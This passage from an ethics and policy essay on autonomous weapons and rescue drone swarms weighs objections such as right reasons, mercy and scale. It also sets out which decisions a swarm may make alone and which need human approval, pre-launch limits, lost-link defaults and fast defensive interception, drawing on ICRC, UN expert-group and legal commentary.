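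*Philosophical Disquisitions* replies that machine learning avoids this problem, because a program can work out its own principles from examples. Language models already respond to moral cases that nobody wrote a rule for, though not reliably. More importantly, if a machine did judge as well as a person, the impossibility of writing a complete moral code would be no reason to expect it to decide worse.

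Their second objection is that good decisions aren't enough, because soldiers ought to act for the right reasons and a machine has no moral reasons at all. It might spare a school because its program gives schools a high score, without understanding why children matter. They hold this view even though they accept that a machine might make fewer factual mistakes, such as misidentifying a target, and fewer practical mistakes, such as reacting too late.

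We care about people's reasons, so a soldier who hates the enemy's ethnic group and enjoys shooting them disturbs us even if every shot is lawful. Yet armies let such soldiers fight, and their legal liability depends mostly on what they do. Few people would replace a hateful soldier who never hits a civilian with a kind one who often does.

Purves and colleagues can answer that armies tolerate some soldiers with bad motives because they can't screen them all out, whereas building a force without moral motives is deliberate. That distinction is fair, but a machine with no moral reasons also doesn't hate anyone. It is more like an autopilot that steers a failing aircraft away from a school than the hateful soldier, and few people would think the autopilot did wrong by not caring about the children.

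Perhaps the reasons that matter are those of the people who build and release the weapon. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* argues that autonomous weapons aren't wrong in principle, and its author's summary on the blog Practical Ethics concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us". The argument is convincing for a short, closely defined attack, but less so for a swarm that flies all day, because the commander's reason for the attack may no longer apply when a drone finds a target.

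The argument about right reasons gives at most a reason against using the machine, and other reasons can outweigh it. The argument would no longer apply if the machine had real moral understanding, though better behaviour alone wouldn't be enough. An army that built such a machine would have to ask whether it could treat it as equipment. The argument can also apply when the target is an object rather than a person, since bombing a power station that supplies a hospital takes moral judgement. Clearing an unoccupied minefield takes very little.

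### Mercy

Soldiers sometimes spare people whom the law allows them to kill. A sniper may see an enemy conscript washing in a stream, think of a younger brother, and not fire. Taking people out of the decision would remove that possibility. The Strategy Bridge's *Respect for Persons and the Ethics of Autonomous Weapons and Decision Support* makes a similar point about courts, where a defendant can ask a human judge to look beyond the letter of the law but has little chance of persuading a machine to do so.

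Engineers could program some leniency into a drone, such as a rule to hold fire whenever an enemy soldier is alone and unarmed. That rule would save the conscript in the stream, and whether it counted as mercy wouldn't matter to him. But it wouldn't help a soldier who held up a photograph of his daughter, unless the software could also understand why the photograph might matter.

The freedom that lets soldiers spare enemies they could lawfully kill also lets them kill people the law protects. Suppose that in 1,000 encounters, soldiers spare 20 such enemies but kill 30 protected people in anger. A machine that followed the law exactly would kill the 20 and spare the 30, so 10 fewer people would die. If the soldiers spared 50 enemies instead of 20, the machine would kill 20 more people than the soldiers did. Nobody knows the real figures, because a decision not to shoot seldom leaves a record.

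Arkin cites a study of American soldiers in the Second World War which found that only 15 per cent had fired at enemy positions, although 80 per cent had the chance. Historians dispute the figure, and Arkin treats it as evidence that people are hard to train to fight. But if many soldiers are reluctant to shoot, some enemies survive because of it, and an army that replaced those soldiers with machines would kill more people, even if every killing were lawful.

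### Killing on a larger scale

Leaders have usually needed the cooperation of many people to kill on a large scale, and have had to risk their own soldiers' lives. The objection from scale starts there:

1. The need for willing soldiers, and the fear of losing them, restrain leaders from starting wars and committing atrocities.
2. Autonomous swarms would let a few people do the same with little risk to their own side.
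3. Such swarms could therefore increase the total harm, even if each attack were more careful.

Suppose an unlawful massacre needs 100 soldiers, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing and raising the alarm. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99 per cent. If three people with a swarm can carry it out, the chance falls to about 14 per cent. Soldiers don't decide independently, and the survey in Iraq suggests that many would stay silent, so the need for a large army is an unreliable safeguard, but a swarm could remove it altogether.

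Developers could program the swarm to refuse unlawful orders, as Arkin's ethical governor was meant to do. Unlike a conscience, however, that safeguard could be removed by anyone able to change the software, and the leaders most likely to order a massacre would have the most reason to remove it.

A safer weapon could also cause more deaths by making war more common. If swarms reduced the civilian deaths in an average war from 1,000 to 600, a two-thirds increase in the number of wars would cancel the benefit. The ICRC's 2018 report lists the fear that greater distance from the battlefield will make violence easier or less controlled. Sparrow observes that armed forces want uncrewed aircraft partly because losing pilots is politically unacceptable. He also expects competition to spread full autonomy, since a country whose weapons wait for human approval would be at a disadvantage against one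 whose weapons don't.

This is a problem for Simpson and Müller's conditions, which compare the risk from autonomous weapons with the risk from an all-human army. They liken the weapons to a dam above a valley that already floods. The dam might collapse, but the villagers are still safer with it. That comparison assumes the war would happen anyway. If a government starts a war only because it has a swarm, the right comparison for civilians on the other side is with peace, and they are clearly worse off.

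This argument has good replies. Missiles and remotely piloted drones also let governments attack without risking their own people, so autonomy adds to an existing problem. Lower risks could make governments more willing to stop a massacre in another country, which they may otherwise refuse to do for fear of casualties. Nobody has measured whether autonomous weapons make wars more likely.

Even so, the objection from scale deserves more weight than the others if machines become very good at judging. It concerns how many people die, so it matters even to those who care only about results, and better technology will probably make the problem worse. It also applies fully to attacks on objects. A government may find it easier to order a swarm to destroy an enemy's factories than to order an attack on people, and the enemy may respond by going to war.

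### Why rescue is different

Withholding a capable machine can also lead to deaths. Suppose 30 people are in the water, there are enough drones to help them all at once, and each person's chance of survival falls by one percentage point for every minute they wait. If a supervisor takes a minute to approve each rescue, the last person waits half an hour, and the delays cause 4.65 deaths on average. If the swarm could start immediately, and its mistakes caused one more death than the supervisor's would, using it without approval would still save 3.65 more lives on average.

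Most of the objections are much weaker for rescue swarms. If a careful rescue service's swarm reaches someone too late, it may be nobody's fault, but the same is true of a human crew. The head of the service can still answer for the decision to use the swarm, like Himmelreich's mountain rescue commander, and the service can compensate someone injured by a falling pack. A person pulled from a river has little reason to complain that the drone felt no compassion. It also isn't sinister for a few people to direct a very large rescue.

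Dignity still matters when software decides who waits. The woman on the car could reasonably object to being treated only as a risk estimate, especially if she can't tell anyone that the estimate is wrong. But the swarm could help her more by deciding faster than a person would, and a loudspeaker and microphone would let her speak to someone without delaying the other rescues.

Mercy matters too, because rescuers sometimes save people by breaking their own rules. A human pilot might ignore the low-battery rule and lose the drone in order to stay with the child in the tree. Better software could learn to make that exception, and a rescue service should want it to if the service values children more than drones.

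The objections become strong again when a rescue swarm would have to harm one person to help another. If it took the raft the woman had tied to her car, she would be entitled to know who decided to take it and why.

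## Which decisions can be left to the swarm, and which must a person make?

A rescue swarm should get a person's approval before it takes someone's raft, but it can't get approval every time it swerves around a chimney. No single rule can cover both, so people need to assign each decision either to the swarm or to a person.

### Six tests

These questions help to settle who should make a decision:

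- How grave is the harm if the decision is wrong, and can anyone undo it? A drone that searches the wrong field can go back, but nobody can reverse a death.
- Is it a question of fact or of value? Whether a car park is empty is a fact, while how much risk to a passer-by is acceptable is a matter of value.
- How reliable is the system at this task, in these conditions? A good record in mapping is no evidence of skill in triage.
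- Is there a safe default, something the drone can do that harms nobody while it waits?
- How much time is there? If a person can't examine the case before the drone must act, approval is only a formality.
- Who will answer for the result? Somebody must have understood the risk and had the power to refuse it.

A swarm shouldn't make a decision that no person will be responsible for, however well the swarm does on the other tests. People should settle questions of value, though they can often do so before the flight. For questions of fact, the best division of work between swarm and person is the one that does the least harm, including harm from delay.

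Suppose software puts 10 in every 100 casualties in the wrong category, and a medic's review cuts that to 6. If each mistake lowers a casualty's chance of survival by 20 percentage points, the review raises the average chance by 0.04 × 20 = 0.8 points, before counting the delay. If each minute of waiting lowers a casualty's chance by 1 point, a 30-second review is worthwhile because the delay reduces it by only 0.5 points, but a two-minute review isn't, because the delay reduces it by 2 points. If each mistake lowered the chance of survival by 60 points, the review would raise the average by 2.4 points, and even a two-minute review would be worthwhile.

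Waiting for a person does almost no harm when the swarm can do something safe in the meantime. A weapon that can hold fire without endangering anyone should therefore wait for a person's decision, even if the review prevents few mistakes.

### Eight decisions

| Decision | Harm if wrong | Fact or value? | Reliability today | Safe default | Time | Who answers | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
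| Avoiding a collision | Lost drones, injury below | Fact | Good in small outdoor tests | Usually braking | Seconds | Service flying the swarm | Swarm |
| Dividing a search area | Late rescue | Both | Good at dividing, weaker at knowing whom it missed | Current plan | Minutes | Search coordinator | Swarm, using priorities people set |
| Landing a failing drone | Injury or death below | Both | Little public evidence | Sites chosen in advance | Seconds or minutes | Service flying the swarm | Swarm, within a risk limit people set |
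| Ranking casualties for help | Death | Both | Poor on severe bleeding | None | Minutes | Medic in charge | Medic, using the swarm's suggestions |
| Intercepting incoming munitions | Death, whether it fires or not | Mostly fact | Long in use, with some fatal errors | None | Seconds | Commander who switches it on | Swarm, under supervision |
| Attacking a military object in an empty area | Death of someone unseen | Both | Depends on object and place | Hold fire | Usually minutes | Commander | Person sets tight limits, swarm may act within them (disputed) |
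| Attacking a person | Death | Both | No public evidence that it is good enough | Usually hold fire | Seconds to hours | Commander | Person, for each target |
| Aborting a mission | Lost mission or late rescue | Mostly fact | Easy to test for simple triggers | Aborting is usually the default | Seconds | Service or commander | Either |

Collision avoidance is the easiest decision to leave to the swarm. If two drones fly towards each other, each at 15 metres a second, they close a gap of 120 metres in four seconds, which does not give an operator enough time to choose a manoeuvre. People still have to decide in advance whether a drone may swerve over a crowd to avoid a collision.

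Dividing a search area also suits software, because a poor division can be corrected if it is noticed soon enough. The swarm can redraw its areas every minute, while the coordinator watches a list of the places that have waited longest and can notice if a remote farmhouse, for example, keeps being left until last.

Landing a failing drone involves a harder trade-off. Suppose a drone loses a motor and has 40 seconds to come down. It can ditch in a river, which would destroy the $20,000 aircraft but endanger nobody, or land in a car park with a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting someone. Always choosing the river would cost, on average, $200 million for each person it saved from being hit. Many towns would choose the car park at that price, and some might not. People can't settle that question in 40 seconds, so the town should set the trade-off beforehand and let the drone apply it.

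Experts disagree about whether a swarm should rank casualties. Longo would have people decide rescue priorities, because the choice involves values and the sensors miss too much. Others argue that more people may die with every minute spent waiting for approval, as in the calculation above. A workable compromise is to let the swarm send idle help to whoever it ranks first, but not remove anyone from the list. Moving one casualty up still pushes others down, so the medic needs to see the whole order and be able to change it.

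For attacks on objects, the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) repeats the proposal to allow only targets that are military by nature. Its example of an excluded target is a bus that carried soldiers in the morning but is carrying civilians again by the time of the strike. Even if a person had approved the bus as a target that morning, it would no longer be a military target when the strike took place.

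Even so, people may enter an "empty area" after it was last checked, and a tank's crew may climb out and surrender. Limiting attacks to objects is useful mainly because software can verify that an object is a tank more easily than it can verify that a person is a fighter.

The sharpest disagreement is over attacks on people. The ICRC wants to ban any autonomous weapon that is triggered by the presence of a person or whose target description represents people. It finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such a weapon would not carry a significant risk of breaking the law. It also fears that police would use these weapons and that armed groups and criminals would acquire them. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the Geneva conference ended, *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, renewed the call for a specific ban.

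By contrast, *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that the duty to spare civilians limits when, where and how armies may use autonomous weapons, but doesn't justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. For now, the two positions should lead to similar conduct. Killing is irreversible, no public evidence shows that software can tell fighters from civilians well enough, and holding fire is usually possible. A person should therefore have to approve each human target, and should have enough time and independent information to refuse. If recognition became very accurate, the two positions would lead to different conduct, because the ICRC's worry about misuse would remain and might even grow.

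Aborting a mission needs the fewest restrictions, because a needless stop usually does little harm. It can do more harm when someone depends on the mission, such as when the swarm is guarding a convoy or guiding a boat to a swimmer, so planners need a substitute ready for those missions.

The same reasoning supports a broader rule that a swarm may narrow its mission but not widen it. It may drop a target, leave an area early or use fewer munitions than the commander allowed, but only a person may add targets, extend the area or time, or allow more munitions. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged governments to keep a similar safeguard in their draft text, under which only a human can change a system's target and mission parameters.

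### Five points at which people can use their judgement

A decision that a swarm makes alone may still have a good deal of human judgement behind it. In the case of the drone with the failed motor, people could contribute at five points:

1. *Setting values.* The town council decides how much risk to bystanders it will accept to save a drone.
2. *Approving the design.* Before buying the swarm, officials test whether a landing that the software rates at 1 in 10,000 is really that safe, including in rain.
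3. *Setting limits before launch.* The supervisor knows that a market will fill the car park until two o'clock, and closes it to landings until then.
4. *Deciding live.* At three o'clock, the operator sees a coach full of evacuees pull in and sends the drone to the river.
5. *Reviewing afterwards.* Investigators find that the software had mistaken the coach for a building, and the town grounds the swarm until the supplier fixes the fault.

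People at one stage can't do the work of those at another. The officials who bought the swarm couldn't have known about the coach, and an operator with 40 seconds couldn't have repaired the recognition software. A later review comes too late to protect anyone already hurt, but it can protect people under later flights.

Governments have drafted a similar division for weapons. Under the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the expert group that meets in Geneva, states would review autonomous weapons and test them realistically before use. Commanders would limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. Somebody would have to be able to deactivate the weapon in time, unless it could disable itself, and states would have to investigate incidents that may have broken the law.

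The draft is vaguest about setting values. It calls for "due regard for ethical considerations" but doesn't specify who should decide how much doubt or civilian risk is acceptable. Officials could work through such questions using the *Scenario Compendium for the Legal, Operational and Technical Analysis* (2026), a collection of realistic cases from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. Discussing written cases gives commanders time to find out why they disagree.

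An army often approves a weapon's design when it buys the weapon. A SIPRI briefing listed by UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, describes procurement as the stage at which buyers carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. If the contract doesn't require a screen that shows the operator which of the drone's assessments are uncertain, a commander can't add one by giving an order on the battlefield.

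Swarms make this approval harder. The expert group's final report, adopted on 4 September 2026, describes an autonomous weapon as weapons and components "operating together". The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that in a network, which device finds a target, which checks it and which attacks may change with the circumstances. If a swarm has six models of drone and uses a different model for each of these three roles, there are 6 × 5 × 4 = 120 possible combinations. A legal reviewer who approves each model separately may never have examined the combination that attacks. A drone bought only for mapping may also need a review if its data can be used in a strike.

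Governments adopted the September report by consensus, but they interpreted its requirement of human control and judgement very differently. According to the transcript of a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said that states should choose their own forms and methods of control. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced last-minute changes and that important paragraphs had been removed. Another United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that the text doesn't require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that in March the American delegation had refused the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

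Türkiye's reading is reasonable, since people can control a weapon by setting good limits without steering it. But a government could use the same reading to justify very loose limits.

### When are limits set before launch enough?

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair of the Geneva talks asked governments whether people could exercise judgement indirectly, before a system selects and engages a target.

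Sari's *Target Selection by Machines* (Lieber Institute, 2026) divides the legal duty to verify a target into four tasks: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the law permits attacking that kind of object, and confirming that the particular object is of that kind. A commander can decide before launch that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets, but can't confirm then whether the vehicle a drone meets an hour later is a launcher or an ice-cream van. A drone that chooses its own target has to make that check itself.

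Sari disputes the ICRC's view that whoever activates a weapon must judge every possible strike in advance. He argues that nobody can verify a target before it has been found, and that the ICRC itself wants attackers to keep gathering information during an attack, which in an autonomous attack only the machine can do. If people literally had to make every legal assessment, he argues, all autonomous weapons would be unlawful, a conclusion the ICRC doesn't draw.

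Sari's objection is sound about matching, but it doesn't show that software can also make the value judgements. He accepts that weighing civilian harm against military advantage is widely thought to be beyond current systems. If a check arises after launch, he says, the weapon can return control to a person, make the assessment itself, or disengage whenever an attack would raise a question it can't handle. Disengaging would rule out many attacks, since even expected damage to a civilian shed calls for a proportionality judgement.

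A swarm that searches for three hours and then needs 90 seconds of a person's attention still saves nearly all the labour. Sari calls returning control to a person "operationally self-defeating" because it slows the attack, which is too strong for this case. His argument is much stronger when the target will disappear in 20 seconds.

In practice, his approach and the ICRC's lead to similar limits, because a current weapon can't weigh civilian harm in a town and so should leave the decision to a person or disengage.

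Limits set before launch are enough if three conditions hold. The commander must be willing to accept every action the limits allow, even the unlikely ones. The important facts must be unlikely to change during the mission, or the drone must reliably notice the change and stop. The same value judgement must also fit every case within the limits. "Attack radars on this airfield for ten minutes" might meet these conditions, but "Attack military vehicles in this city today" would not, because attacking a truck beside a bakery needs a different judgement from attacking one in a depot.

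The effects of limiting a swarm's area and its time multiply. Suppose one civilian vehicle an hour enters each 100 square kilometres of a region. If a swarm is confined to 10 square kilometres for 15 minutes, 0.025 vehicles will enter its area on average, or one in every 40 missions. If it operates over 100 square kilometres for six hours, the average is six vehicles, 240 times as many.

A cap on the number of attacks limits how many times a swarm can repeat a mistake before a person checks, though it doesn't make the software more accurate. If every drone mistakes the same kind of van for a launcher, and 20 such vans pass, a swarm without a cap could attack all 20. With a cap of two, a person must look at the results before a third attack.

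### What should a drone do when it loses its link?

Hills, broken radios and enemy jamming can cut a drone off from its operator. Its software then needs a default action, usually to return, wait or continue.

| Default | Advantage | Main danger | Suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return | The service recovers the drone and its data | It abandons someone it was helping | Completed searches, undelivered cargo |
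| Wait | A short break in contact costs little | The battery runs out, perhaps above people | Brief breaks over safe ground |
| Continue | The job doesn't depend on the radio | The drone can't learn of new facts or orders | Searching and mapping |

Suppose a search drone loses its link when it is 8 minutes from base and has 30 minutes of battery left, 5 of which it must keep in reserve. It has 17 minutes to spare. If it returns at once and the link recovers just as it lands, it has wasted a 16-minute round trip. Hovering for two minutes first would make sense if most breaks in the link are shorter than that, but the drone could keep searching during that time.

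Once the drone finds somebody, continuing to search delays the news. If it finds them after 3 minutes and searches for the remaining 14, the news reaches the base 22 minutes after the discovery. Flying back immediately would cut this to 8 minutes, and passing the message to a drone that still has a link could cut it further. The best default is therefore to search until the drone finds someone, then carry or relay the news.

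Returning to base can cause problems when a whole group loses contact. Ten drones converging on one landing pad may endanger people living nearby, and they may cross airspace closed after the link failed. Jamming can also block satellite navigation, so a drone may be unable to locate its base exactly. Each drone needs its own route and height, and a nearby landing site in case it can't get home.

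An armed drone may need to keep flying to reach a safe place, but in general it should stop selecting targets. Returning with a live munition could endanger its own crew, and waiting until the battery fails could leave explosives in a farmer's field. The December draft from Geneva mentions mechanisms that let a weapon deactivate or neutralise itself, which would reduce the danger from explosives left behind if they still work after a hard landing.

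This default gives the enemy a reason to jam the link, because a weapon that loses its link stops attacking. The enemy can then defend a tank column with a transmitter, which is a serious drawback, especially for a country under invasion. But jamming removes the human check without giving the drone better information, so losing the link is not in itself a reason to trust the drone's judgement more. If drones were allowed to attack without a link, an operator could also avoid supervision by switching off the radio.

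Losing the link should never give a drone permission to use force that it didn't already have. A commander could decide before launch that the drones may finish an attack on a particular radar without a link for five minutes, because the target and time would be limited tightly enough. The commander couldn't sensibly give the same permission for any fighters the drones happened to find. The rule can be looser in rescue. If a swimmer is drowning and no operator can answer, a drone with a clear drop point should release its life jacket.

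### Attacks that come faster than people can react

A missile that travels at 300 metres a second and appears on radar 12 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds. Twenty attack drones flying at 50 metres a second, detected at 2 kilometres, also arrive in 40 seconds. An operator who had to approve every interception would have 2 seconds per drone, so requiring approval would in effect let some through.

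The case for letting a defensive swarm act alone is strongest when its targets are objects, waiting for a person's approval isn't safe, and the swarm can operate in a small area for a short time. A person can still decide when to switch it on, check that no friendly or civilian aircraft is expected, and switch it off when the attack ends.

But a fast defence can still misidentify its target. If it mistakes an airliner for a missile, it can kill everyone aboard before its supervisor understands the display. Even a correct interception can drop debris on a street. Commanders who expect a long alert should limit how long the automatic mode stays on, because a supervisor who was attentive for the first ten minutes may not be after six hours.

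The need to intercept a missile in 40 seconds also does not justify an automatic attack on whoever launched it. A counter-attack may be urgent because the launcher could fire again or drive away, but a person usually has time at least to ask what else is near it. If both sides automated their counter-attacks, one false alarm could start a series of strikes that neither government had chosen.

### An enemy that accepts no limits

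Some enemies will let their weapons attack without a person's approval, and an army that requires approval may lose engagements because of it. Under article 51 of Additional Protocol I, that army must still meet its duties towards civilians, including those on the enemy's side, even when the enemy breaks the same duties.

The military disadvantage is also limited, because under the allocation in the table software already handles collision avoidance, routes, searching and interception, the tasks in which seconds matter most often. A careful army gives up speed mainly when it attacks people, or objects with civilians nearby. It can recover some of that speed by adding operators, improving its radios and having people examine targets in advance. A reckless enemy may hit its own troops or waste munitions on civilian vehicles.

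These replies don't remove the disadvantage. When infantry attack a trench at night, a defender who spends 20 seconds on each approval may be overrun, and defeat may expose the civilians behind the trench to far worse harm than a faulty drone would cause. A government might then loosen a limit, in which case a named person should authorise the change for a stated place and period and be accountable for the results. The software would be no better at recognising surrender in an emergency, so the looser limit should cover vehicles and munitions long before it covers people.
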